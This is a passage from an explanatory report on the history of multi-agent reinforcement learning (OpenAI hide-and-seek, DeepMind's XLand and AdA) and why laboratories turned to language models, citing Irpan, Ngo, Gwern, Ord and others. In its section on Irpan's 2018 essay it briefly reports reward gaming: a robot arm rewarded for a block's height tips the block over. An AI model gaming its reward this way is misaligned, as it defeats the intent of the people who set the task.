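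| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from random weights, but slower to learn |

Three wins out of five by small margins is a weak result after hundreds of millions of episodes. The last row is the most striking. Hiders had built shelters to protect themselves for most of their training, but they learned to build one around a cylinder more slowly than an agent that had never built a shelter.

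The team also tested agents from each of the six phases. Memory seemed to improve as the game advanced, and the phase-six agent did 20 per cent better than the phase-one agent on lock and return. But skill at handling objects was hardly related to the phase. An agent from the first phase, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well on the two construction tasks as agents that had mastered forts and ramps. Counting was best in the first phase and then got worse.

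Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning that the network had learned to move boxes only as part of winning at hide-and-seek and couldn't apply that ability to a new purpose. They suggest that the agents could reuse some of what they had learned about recognising objects and positions, but not the skills themselves, which would explain the small gains. That seems plausible, though the experiments didn't test it directly. If it's correct, making agents use each skill for many different purposes might help.

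The researchers also described the game's strategy space as "inherently bounded" and said that agents probably wouldn't go beyond the six phases without changes to the world. They still saw the work as a proof of concept and released the code so that others could add to it.

### XLand

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) introduced XLand to address the limitation of earlier systems to a single game. XLand varies the game as well as the map and the opponents.

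An XLand task has three parts: a *world*, with its terrain and objects; a *game*, which gives each player a goal; and the policies of the other players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, build the goals from simple statements that are either true or false, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". A goal joins some of these with "and" to form an option, and may offer several options joined with "or". At each moment the reward is

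$$r_g(s) = \max_{i}\;\min_{j}\;\phi_{ij}(s)$$

where φ is 1 if statement *j* of option *i* is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or else to see the opponent. An agent that holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one gets 0 from the first option, because one of its two statements is false. If it can see the opponent it gets 1 from the second, so its reward is 1.

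With about 200 such statements and up to three options of three statements each, there are more than 10^37 different games for two players. Some are purely competitive, like hide-and-seek, where exactly one player scores at any moment. In others, both players share a goal and must cooperate, and many games fall in between. The agents had a first-person view and knew their own goal, but not the other players' goals.

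Choosing tasks from such a large space was the main difficulty. Training on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't work well. DeepMind used three nested processes instead:

1. Each agent learned by RL on a stream of new tasks, and the system selected tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for that agent.
2. A population of agents trained in parallel. The rules for selecting tasks evolved along with them, much as the reward tables had in Capture the Flag, and favoured those that led to broad ability.
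3. When a generation had finished training, the next began by imitating its best agents and also played against them.

The first process resembles Clune's tentative proposal for judging environments and the way POET chose its obstacle courses. Competition between agents still mattered, but a program now supplied much of the variety.

The final agents came from the fifth generation. Each had experienced 200 billion steps across 3.4 million tasks and about 700,000 games. An episode of 900 steps represents two minutes, so 200 billion steps is roughly 845 years of continuous play.

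DeepMind tested the agents on tasks it had kept out of training. The main test set combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of other players. The agents scored in every task except a handful that were impossible even for humans. Without further training, they also did well on versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which had been among their training games.

An agent "scored" if it satisfied its goal for even one step out of 900, which is a low standard. DeepMind also measured how long agents kept their goals satisfied, but compared the results with those of the best mixture of its own trained agents. This comparison tracks progress well but doesn't show how close the agents were to human or perfect play.

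The agents' most useful general habit was trial and error. When they didn't know what to do, they moved objects around until they recognised that they had met the goal, then stopped. They sometimes propped up an object to make a ramp. DeepMind notes that such behaviour "often appear[s] to be accidental", though it happened consistently.

The agents failed some hand-made tasks, including those that required several ramps in a row. If the target was across a chasm, they fell in and got stuck, probably because they could always climb out of holes in the training worlds. In another task, the other player followed the agent everywhere, and the agent only had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agents never discovered this, even after billions of steps with other players, because they didn't experiment with the other player's behaviour as they did with objects.

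Stooke and colleagues report that 100 million steps of further training on a new task, which took about 30 minutes on DeepMind's computers, could greatly improve an agent's score, while agents that started from random weights often learned nothing in the same time. These agents transferred their skills much better than the hide-and-seek agents did, which supports the idea that using skills in many contexts makes them easier to reuse. However, those 30 minutes amount to about five months of play at XLand's speed.

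Readers at the time disagreed about how much these results meant. Enthusiasts compared XLand with GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and expected larger versions of XLand to improve as much as GPT-1's far more capable successors had. Sceptics pointed out that the physics never changed and that every goal combined a few simple relations. They also thought that recognising a solution when it turns up is much easier than planning one. The sceptics described the evidence more accurately. The agents were general across a very large number of tasks, but all those tasks were built from a small set of parts that people had designed.

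### AdA

DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023), describes AdA, a system designed to learn new tasks during play without further training. A new version of XLand added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, a black cube and a yellow pyramid might turn into the purple sphere that the agent needs, while another pair might vanish. The agent has to discover these rules by experiment.

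The agent got several attempts at each task. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory of the earlier ones. Its weights stayed fixed across attempts, so any improvement had to come from that memory. RL therefore rewarded networks that were good at exploring first and then using what they had found. Sutskever had described this kind of meta-learning in 2018, and DeepMind called the result in-context learning, the term already used for language models.

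AdA used a large transformer, the design behind most language models, so it could refer back to a long series of earlier observations. As in XLand, an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. On new tasks, AdA improved within minutes, over a few attempts, about as fast as human players. It did better with a larger network, a longer memory and a wider range of training tasks.

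Of all the attempts to develop general ability from scratch, AdA came closest to learning quickly in unfamiliar situations. But it was tested in the same simulator it had trained in, with familiar shapes, controls and kinds of goal. It could work out a new rule about cubes and pyramids because it had trained on a vast number of other rules about them. Its training could not have taught it arithmetic or the meaning of a sentence.

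Competition was also less central. Many of AdA's tasks had only one player, and in its multi-player experiments the players cooperated. New challenges came from a program that generated and selected tasks, rather than from rivals as in hide-and-seek. DeepMind's standard of success had also changed. The AdA paper opens by noting that large pretrained models had become impressively adaptable and that RL had not yet fully matched them.

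## How the laboratories turned to language models, 2017 to 2023

OpenAI was training language models before it published most of its multi-agent experiments. In April 2017, two months before the "stepping stones" post, it described a network that had learned to distinguish positive from negative sentiment just by predicting text. For the next three years, the company worked on both language models and simulated worlds, and some people there believed in both approaches.

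### Two lines of work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training took a month on four graphics chips. The researchers then fed the network's 4,096 internal values into a simple classifier that labelled sentences as positive or negative. The classifier was right 91.8 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 90.2 per cent for the previous best system. A variant needed only 232 labelled examples to match a leading system trained on 6,920.

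One of the 4,096 values contained nearly all the information about sentiment. By overwriting it, the researchers could make the network write favourable or hostile reviews. They had never trained the network to recognise sentiment, but knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps to predict what comes next. OpenAI suspected that large networks trained on prediction would often pick up useful concepts this way. The evidence was narrow, because the method did worse on long documents and on text that didn't resemble reviews.

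Two of the people behind that work, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, also worked on the model now known as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a network on a large body of varied text, then fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for each task. Four months before the release, Sutskever had told students at MIT that competition among agents might lead to general intelligence.

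| Year | Language models at OpenAI | Games, simulated worlds and robots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sentiment neuron (April) | "Stepping stones" post (June), simulated sumo |
| 2018 | GPT-1 (June) | OpenAI Five starts training (June) |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (February) | OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 world champions (April), hide-and-seek, robot hand with a Rubik's Cube (October) |
| 2020 | Scaling laws (January), GPT-3 (May) | OpenAI decides to stop robotics research (October) |

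Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who ran its robotics team, later described this period on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*. He said OpenAI had started "all sorts of projects" without a clear idea of what it wanted to build, and narrowed its focus as it learned more. Before the Dota project, some colleagues thought RL might be a dead end. Unexpectedly, existing methods worked extremely well once OpenAI scaled them up. The company's biggest success in games therefore also strengthened its belief in scale, and that belief soon benefited language models more than agents.

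### GPT-2 and the scaling laws

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarising without the task-specific fine-tuning that GPT-1 had needed. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would misuse the full model.

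A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens as such models grow. They trained many networks of different sizes and found that the prediction error falls along a smooth curve called a power law. If a model has N weights, and neither text nor training time is in short supply, its error is roughly

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

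L is the average error per token, measured as in the "kettle" example at the start of this report, and N_c is a constant fitted to the results. Multiplying the number of weights by ten reduces the error by about 16 per cent. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 would have 175 billion, so the formula predicts a fall in L from about 2.30 to 1.60. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would double, from about 0.10 to 0.20.

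Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amounts of text and computing, and some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The network's exact shape made little difference. A laboratory could therefore estimate how much a larger model would reduce the error before paying to train it. The laws didn't predict which new abilities would come with the lower error, so people still had to train the model to find out.

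According to Zaremba, this line of research grew out of safety work. OpenAI wanted to foresee what it would take to build AGI, so some of its staff studied how results depended on resources. They then realised they could make the models much better by scaling them up.

As Irpan (2024) recounts, DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that, for a fixed computing budget, models should be smaller and train on more text than Kaplan's results had suggested. The finding that more computing reliably reduces the error still held.

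### GPT-3 learns from its input

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. Tom Brown and colleagues tested how well it could learn a task from examples in its input, and their results were the first strong evidence for such in-context learning.

When given worked examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones, but only about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64 per cent of questions correctly without examples and 71 per cent with them. Even with examples, it did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

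These scores were uneven, and specially trained systems still beat GPT-3 on many tests, but its breadth was what mattered for the multi-agent programme. The hide-and-seek agents had needed more training for every new task, and their old skills had helped little. A user could get GPT-3 to attempt arithmetic, translation or trivia just by changing the prompt.

Many researchers weren't impressed at first. Gwern, a writer and early champion of scaling, recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* "much scoffing" at the cost of a model that improved benchmark scores only moderately. He wrote this two years later, when the contrast with those early doubts flattered his own side. Still, his account suggests that researchers did not all change course at once.

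### One researcher's change of mind

Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, recorded his views in public essays in 2018, 2020 and 2024. They are one person's opinions, but he wrote them down at the time, so they aren't shaped by hindsight.

Irpan (2018), who worked on deep reinforcement learning himself, complained about its shortcomings in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. One of the best Atari systems of the time needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach typical human performance on games that people pick up in minutes. Results also depended on luck. When he trained an agent ten times on a very simple pendulum task, changing only the random seed, three of the runs failed, and he wrote that a 30 per cent failure rate "counts as working" in deep RL.

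Rewards were also hard to design. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to lift a block rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, and the arm learned to tip the block over instead. When Irpan looked for uses of deep RL in real products, he found only two convincing ones, both at Google.

Irpan was just as worried about agents that learn from one another. In a DeepMind experiment, pairs of agents learned to play laser tag. When the researchers paired players from two separate training runs, they did much worse, although the runs had differed only in their random numbers, because each agent had learned to deal with its own partner. He thought self-play worked best when both sides learned at the same speed, since otherwise the faster learner would exploit the weaker one and become too specialised.

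Even so, he wanted more people to work on deep RL, and he expected it to improve. In one future he found plausible, researchers would train a model by some other method first and use RL only to fine-tune it, as DeepMind had done with the first AlphaGo.

Two years later he thought AGI would come sooner than he had expected. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020), he defined it as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. He updated the forecast again in 2024:

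| | Made in 2015 | Made in 2020 | Made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of AGI by | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% chance of AGI by | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% chance of AGI by | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |
| Share of progress he credits to computing power | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Irpan wrote in his 2020 essay that deep RL had improved slightly faster than he expected. He had also shortened his forecast before people began experimenting with GPT-3, so the essay is not simply a verdict against RL. He admitted that the exact years in the forecast came from "a gut feeling".

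He was most surprised by learning without labels. He had assumed that larger models would need ever more examples labelled by people, and that this would slow the field down. But GPT-3 had learned from messy web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence. By contrast, he saw OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project as a year of people working out how to vary the simulator so that the robot would cope with reality.

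Irpan also wrongly thought it would be very hard to give goals to GPT-3, which had none of its own. By 2024, he conceded that fairly simple further training on examples of instructions had been enough to make models follow them. His old hope that RL would be applied on top of a model trained in another way had come true, "except I'm not happy about it". The choice of RL algorithm now seemed to matter much less than the data used with it.

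Two years after Irpan's first essay, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new methods had tackled most of the problems Irpan listed, including inefficient use of data and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. So deep RL was still improving when the laboratories changed their priorities.

### Teams that closed

OpenAI's robotics team wanted to build general-purpose robots by training them in simulation. Its best-known system, a robot hand, trained on the equivalent of 13,000 years of experience and could solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. News that OpenAI had disbanded the team came out in July 2021 (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). According to a statement in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, OpenAI made the decision in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper.

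Zaremba made the decision himself. When the team started, its members thought they could "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", which was also the basic hope of the multi-agent programme. He had since come to believe that pretraining made a model more intelligent at about a hundredth of the cost. He gave no measurements, so the number is only a figure of speech. Robots had no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from, and he thought they might have to wait until models could understand video.

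He didn't think the robotics approach had failed. If OpenAI had been a robotics company, he said, it would probably have continued. OpenAI told VentureBeat that RL with human feedback, in which people's judgements provide the reward, had led to faster progress.

The closure of Uber AI Labs is much weaker evidence of a turn to language models. The group was one of the programme's three main centres and had produced the POET obstacle courses and Clune's plan for AI-generating algorithms. Uber closed it in May 2020, the month the GPT-3 paper appeared, but for unrelated financial reasons. Abril (2020), in *Uber's new plan*, reports that the company had lost $8.5 billion the year before and that the pandemic had cut its rides business by 80 per cent in April. Uber was laying off a quarter of its staff and dropping most work outside rides and deliveries.

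### DeepMind and the merger

DeepMind turned to language models later than OpenAI. Richard Ngo, who was a research engineer at DeepMind until about 2020 and then worked at OpenAI, said on the podcast Manifold that many of his DeepMind colleagues would otherwise have been professors. He said the company spread its effort over many lines of research, including those of a neuroscience team and a multi-agent team, and that Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, was closely involved in choosing among them.

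Ngo was most struck by how little work there was on language. Most of the work that did exist used language to steer agents in simulated worlds. He thinks the leadership believed that intelligence needed "grounded, embodied data", meaning experience of acting in a world. The multi-agent team believed this most strongly. AlphaGo had worked, so the natural next step seemed to be richer worlds in which agents could play against one another.

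Ngo was speaking more than five years later and saw only part of a large company, but DeepMind's publications fit his account. In 2021, *Reward is enough* expressed doubt that text alone would be sufficient, and the XLand agents appeared the same year. DeepMind also built large language models, and in December 2021 it presented Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3. It continued to pursue simulated worlds as well, and the AdA paper came out as late as January 2023.

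OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, putting Google under pressure to respond. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, where researchers had helped to invent the transformer. Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind. Google said that combining the two groups' talent and computing would speed up its progress. The merged laboratory's first big project was Gemini, a family of models trained on text, images and other data. Hassabis told *Wired* that summer that Gemini would combine some of the strengths of DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems with the abilities of large language models.

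### Lost priority or a shrinking field

Research on RL continued after it was no longer the leading area. The first Reinforcement Learning Conference, held in 2024, suggests that the field was large enough to support its own meeting, although some researchers may have wanted one because work on language models was crowding the general conferences.

In 2024 Irpan described a change of mood and direction more than a decline in numbers. RL had less hype, he wrote, and it was hard to justify looking for better general algorithms when the same computing could go into more pretraining. Robot learning had moved towards imitation learning. Specialised transfer methods, which had once excited researchers by using five tasks to speed up learning a sixth, had largely fallen out of use. He noted that some of this was true at least in his own "research bubble".

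### Better results or better funding

One explanation for the turn is that language models produced better results. Another is that money and hardware favoured them. In 2020 Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was deep learning, whose central ideas were decades old when graphics chips, designed for video games, made them practical.

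Language models benefited from parallel chips and the internet's huge supply of text, though nobody had planned either with language models in mind. A transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A game, by contrast, has to run one step after another, often on ordinary processors, before the agent has anything to learn from.

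Game-playing research had large computing budgets before language models did. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, used far more computing than outside estimates for GPT-2, which OpenAI released while OpenAI Five was still training. GPT-3 then used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five, but by that time GPT-2 and the scaling laws had given OpenAI a reason to use that much.

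Revenue better explains what came afterwards. Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, before OpenAI had a language model to sell. Robotics is expensive, and the hide-and-seek research had no paying customers. By the time news broke that OpenAI had closed its robotics team, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, and VentureBeat suggested that economic realities might lie behind the closure.

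In 2020 Irpan had imagined a scenario in which a useful product would bring in money, the money would pay for a larger model, and research would concentrate on the few methods that improved with scale. He thought it unlikely because so many things had to go right. In 2024 he wrote that all of it had happened.

The order of events suggests that research results started the turn to language models and that money then made it very hard to reverse. GPT-2 and the scaling laws came before language models earned any significant income. Zaremba gave data as his reason for closing his team, although as a co-founder he has an interest in presenting the decision as scientific. After ChatGPT, a laboratory that wanted to stay with simulated worlds would have had to give up customers and investors. No one has since spent a comparable sum on competing agents that learn from scratch, so there is no equal-cost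 comparison to test Hooker's explanation against the simpler one.

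## Why prediction on human text outran competition from scratch

Revenue helps to explain why the laboratories stayed with language models, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 could already do a wider range of tasks than any game-playing agent before language models earned much money. Researchers have offered five main reasons why predicting human text worked better than competition from scratch. Text gives a network more to learn from at each step. Agents that start from scratch seldom find a reward. The simulated worlds may have been the wrong ones, the skills that agents learned there didn't carry over, and anything like a full rerun of evolution would take too much computation. These reasons overlap, and there is a serious reply to each.

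### How much each step of training teaches

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach the fourth of their six phases. Each episode had 144 scored steps, so the game produced about 19 billion scores. That is nearly twice the number of tokens in GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text, which came to about 10 billion at roughly four characters per token.

But each score carried very little information. It was either +1 or −1, and one team's score was always the opposite of the other's, so the two together carried at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. They usually carried less, because a hider in view at one step is probably still in view at the next. If visibility changed once every 24 steps on average, each score would carry about a quarter of a bit, an episode 36 bits, and all 132.3 million episodes about 4.8 billion bits.

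At every position in its training text, a language model must predict which of tens of thousands of possible tokens comes next. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start of training, and about 3 bits for most of it, once the network can predict much of the text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which at 3 bits each come to 900 billion bits, nearly 190 times the hide-and-seek total.

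The type of feedback matters too. In pretraining the network gets the right answer, whereas a reward only grades the answer that the learner happened to give. If the learner has a chance *p* of being right, the information it can get from one attempt is

$$I_{\text{answer}} = -\log_2 p \qquad\qquad I_{\text{reward}} = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The second formula gives an average over right and wrong attempts.

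| Chance of being right | Learner sees the right answer | Learner finds out only whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 15.6 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An untrained model that guesses at random among 50,000 tokens learns almost nothing from a reward, because rewards are most informative when the learner succeeds about half the time. Self-play suits RL well partly because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near one half.

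The learner also has to work out which of its actions earned the reward. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RL as "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. After a long attempt, the learner gets a single number and applies it to everything it did, including any wrong turns before the right answer. This criticism applies best to the simplest methods, since Q-learning and related methods assign credit more selectively.

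A shortage of information might also explain why game-playing networks stayed small. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that extra weights don't help much if the rewards supply too little information to set their values. DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar benefited from more computation and more games, but they had far fewer weights than today's language models, and the hide-and-seek agents had 1.6 million.

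AlphaGo Zero is the best counterexample because it used search, which the hide-and-seek agents lacked, to make its training signal dense. Its three-day run produced some 700 million positions, each with its own targets from the search, rather than just 4.9 million game results.

Better methods have also greatly reduced the amount of play an agent needs to learn a game, which Irpan complained about in 2018. *EfficientZero*, an explanation of a later agent of that name, reports that after about two hours on each of 26 Atari games, the agent's median score was 116 per cent of the human level. The previous best for the same amount of play was about 41 per cent. EfficientZero also relies partly on prediction, because it gets extra training signal by learning to predict what its actions will do, but it still has to learn each game separately.

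But more information is not necessarily more useful. Ord concedes that a lot of text is of little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas success or failure nearly always matters to the task. Millidge's main point is similar: all of the few bits in a reward concern the task, while most of the bits in text do not. He concludes that RL can quickly improve a network that already has most of what a task requires, but provides too little information to teach a network language from scratch. That seems right, so the density argument is strong against learning everything from scratch but much weaker against RL in general.

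### Finding the first reward

Karpathy helped with OpenAI's attempt to build a general agent with Universe, and he now considers the period's focus on games "a misstep" that OpenAI shared with much of the field. He told Patel that he had always doubted games would lead to AGI. He wanted an agent more like an accountant, so his own project trained agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse.

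Karpathy thinks that project was a mistake too, because it came far too early. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward. Suppose a web form gives a reward only if the agent types one particular five-letter word. Typing five random letters will succeed about once in 11.9 million attempts, and until then the agent has nothing to learn from. An agent that can read the instructions may succeed on the first attempt. In his view, the network first needs good internal representations of its task and surroundings, and language models provide them. Developers now train computer-using agents on top of such models.

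Shunyu Yao, a researcher who has built agents from language models, gives a similar diagnosis in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the "priors", or what the agent knows before it starts. For decades researchers worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then turned to environments, hoping that if it could turn every digital world into an RL environment, a good algorithm would produce an AGI for computers. It made great progress in Dota 2 and with robot hands, but never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web. Yao argues that the missing part was the priors, which came from language pretraining, a method unrelated to RL.

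Yao's own early work complicates this explanation by showing that knowledge of language was not enough. In 2019 he used RL to train GPT-2 to play text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". The agent needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't help with the next.

Yao noticed that people do well at a new game because they can stop and think. A player might reason that a dungeon is dangerous, that no weapon is in sight, and that the locked chests are worth checking. In classical RL, letting an agent think like this should make learning harder, because it adds a limitless number of actions that don't change the world. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds $1 million. A random pick is worth $500,000 on average, but nothing if infinitely many empty boxes are added. Pretraining helps because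 it exposes the model to a great deal of human reasoning, which makes it more likely to produce useful thoughts. Yao admits that he can't fully explain why this works so well.

Supporters of the multi-agent programme had expected competition to solve the problem of getting a first reward. In a game like Go, one side wins even if both play at random, so an untrained agent gets rewards from the start. AlphaGo Zero and the hide-and-seek agents began with random weights and made rapid progress.

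Competition from scratch works well for some games, but its reach is limited. It rewards whatever beats the current opponent, which may not lead towards a skill that helps only after thousands of correct actions. AlphaStar's agents remained very weak without human games to learn from, and humanoid wrestlers needed a separate reward for standing up before they could learn to fight. Many useful tasks, such as filling in a tax return, have no opponent, and doing them slightly better than a rival doesn't lead to doing them correctly.

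Language models haven't solved exploration either. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that they mostly avoid the need for it, because human text already covers so many situations. When the text doesn't cover a situation, developers add examples of the behaviour they want. This works very well for tasks that people have already written about, but it may help less with discoveries that nobody has made yet, which were part of the attraction of learning from scratch.

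### Whether the worlds were wrong

An agent that finds plenty of rewards may still learn only a narrow skill. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (July 2020), Richard Ngo asks whether a generally intelligent agent would do much better than any other in a given training environment, and separately whether training can reach such an agent through a series of small improvements. General intelligence might help a StarCraft player, for example, but training could settle on a specialist long before it produced a general agent.

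The "easy paths hypothesis" is that many environments lead to general intelligence, while the "hard paths hypothesis" is that few do and most learners get stuck with specialised skills. Ngo was uncertain but took the hard version seriously. People had once expected that chess, and later Go and StarCraft, would require general intelligence, but a narrow system was enough each time.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species gets as many neurons as a human, with no increase in weight or energy use. Its body stays the same, but its brain structure can evolve for 100 million years. Almost any species would develop some new mental skills useful in its surroundings, but Ngo expects that most would never reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Many are too solitary to benefit from language, and others can't handle complex tools. Humans had large groups, cooked food,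 long childhoods, nimble fingers and flexible voices, among other things. If general intelligence needed many of these at once, a designer would struggle to build them all into a simulator, especially since nobody has a complete list.

Gwern objected that a shortage of environments wasn't holding the field back. If it were, he argued, researchers should already have mastered the environments they had. The lack of a simulator had never been the obstacle to solving Go, and more Atari games would not have helped agents that struggled with *Montezuma's Revenge*. OpenAI's Universe had enough tasks and still failed. Text wasn't scarce either, since OpenAI had collected so much for GPT-3 that training didn't cover all of it even once.

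Ngo replied that progress on existing environments was irrelevant, because different ones might have brought the field much closer to AGI. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future. If not, he argued, environments would eventually become a bottleneck. He accepted that the claim was weaker as a description of 2020, and agreed that GPT-3 had made him think the environment mattered less than he had believed.

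Later results favoured Gwern on the narrower question, because the text was already available and larger networks kept getting better at predicting it. But the turn to language models also supports Ngo's idea that what a network learns depends heavily on what it trains on. AdA used the same general type of network as GPT-3, but it trained on tasks with cubes and pyramids and became good at such tasks. The two systems also differed in size and training method, so the comparison is only suggestive.

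In Ngo's terms, human text may be one of the rare environments that offer an easy path at least part of the way to general intelligence. In 2020 he doubted that it would go all the way, and thought that models trained only on text might stop improving before they could reason well. Laboratories later added RL to improve their models' reasoning, so nobody has cleanly tested that prediction.

### Skills that stayed in one world

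Training DeepMind's Atari system on one game usually made it worse at learning another, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. DeepMind's best Go program couldn't play noughts and crosses. The hide-and-seek agents transferred their skills poorly, even to new tasks with the same boxes.

Text has no such boundary between tasks. A page about baking might double the quantities in a recipe, convert a temperature and explain why dough rises. A network needs some arithmetic, knowledge of units and idea of cause and effect to predict that page well. The next page might be about Greek philosophy or particle physics, and the same weights have to predict that too. Pretraining on text therefore supplies, on a vast scale, the varied practice that Baker and colleagues thought their agents lacked, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

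Text covers everything people have written about, and no one has built a simulator with anything like that range. The most important counterargument is that breadth doesn't have to come from text. XLand's agents succeeded at unfamiliar games, which suggests that the narrow range of most simulated worlds, rather than RL or competition itself, kept other agents from generalizing.

Language models may also transfer less well than they appear to. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that pretraining doesn't generalise very far, and only appears to because the text covers so much. Yao's text-adventure agent is consistent with this. Most tests of language models also involve things people write about, which is a general problem with the comparison.

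The training text's broad coverage can't be the whole explanation, however. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definitions of made-up words, and it could generally use them in sensible sentences. The training text can't have contained those words, so the model must have learned something about how definitions work. The wide range of examples and the ability to pick up new patterns probably each account for part of the success, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

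Language also makes a model's skills much easier to use, because a person can ask for almost anything in a sentence. An agent in a simulated world could have quite general abilities and still look useless, because nobody could tell it what to do. Language models may therefore seem more intelligent than such agents partly because they are easier to communicate with.

### Whether the programme had enough computing

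One possible excuse for the programme is that it never got the resources that language models did. The figures support this only in part:

| System | Weights | Training computing (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, up to the fourth phase (2019) | 1.6 million | Probably less than 1 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | About 20, from outside estimates |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | 159 million | About 770 |
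| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | About 3,640 |

OpenAI Five used nearly 40 times as much computing as GPT-2. It played its one game superbly, while GPT-2 could attempt many things but was bad at most of them, so neither was simply better. But more computing cannot be the only reason language models became broader, because for a while they had much less of it.

The hide-and-seek figure is a rough estimate. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each step of experience, so 1.6 million weights and 31.7 billion steps require about 3 × 10^17 operations, or less than a hundredth of a petaflop/s-day. This leaves out the physics simulation and the repeated use of some weights within a step, but even a total a hundred times higher would still be well below GPT-2's.

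Game-playing research therefore did not lack computing, but the experiment that best represented the programme's central idea was tiny. A supporter could fairly say that nobody has tried open-ended competition at the scale of GPT-3, but it is much less clear that a bigger run would have helped. Baker and colleagues didn't expect their game to go beyond its six phases, so they would have needed a much richer world before they could make good use of a thousand times more computing. Building one would have raised Ngo's problem again, whereas OpenAI's language researchers could simply add text and weights.

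### The cost of repeating evolution

A simulation on nature's scale might produce general intelligence where a small world did not. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take in their 2012 paper on evolution and AI. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. They estimated that running 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16.

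Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She assumed that our ancestors over the past billion years were, on average, about as complex as a nematode worm, whose nervous system might perform 10^4 operations per second. She also assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

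$$10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} \times 3\times10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 3\times10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Her central estimate was roughly 10^41, about 300 million billion times the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

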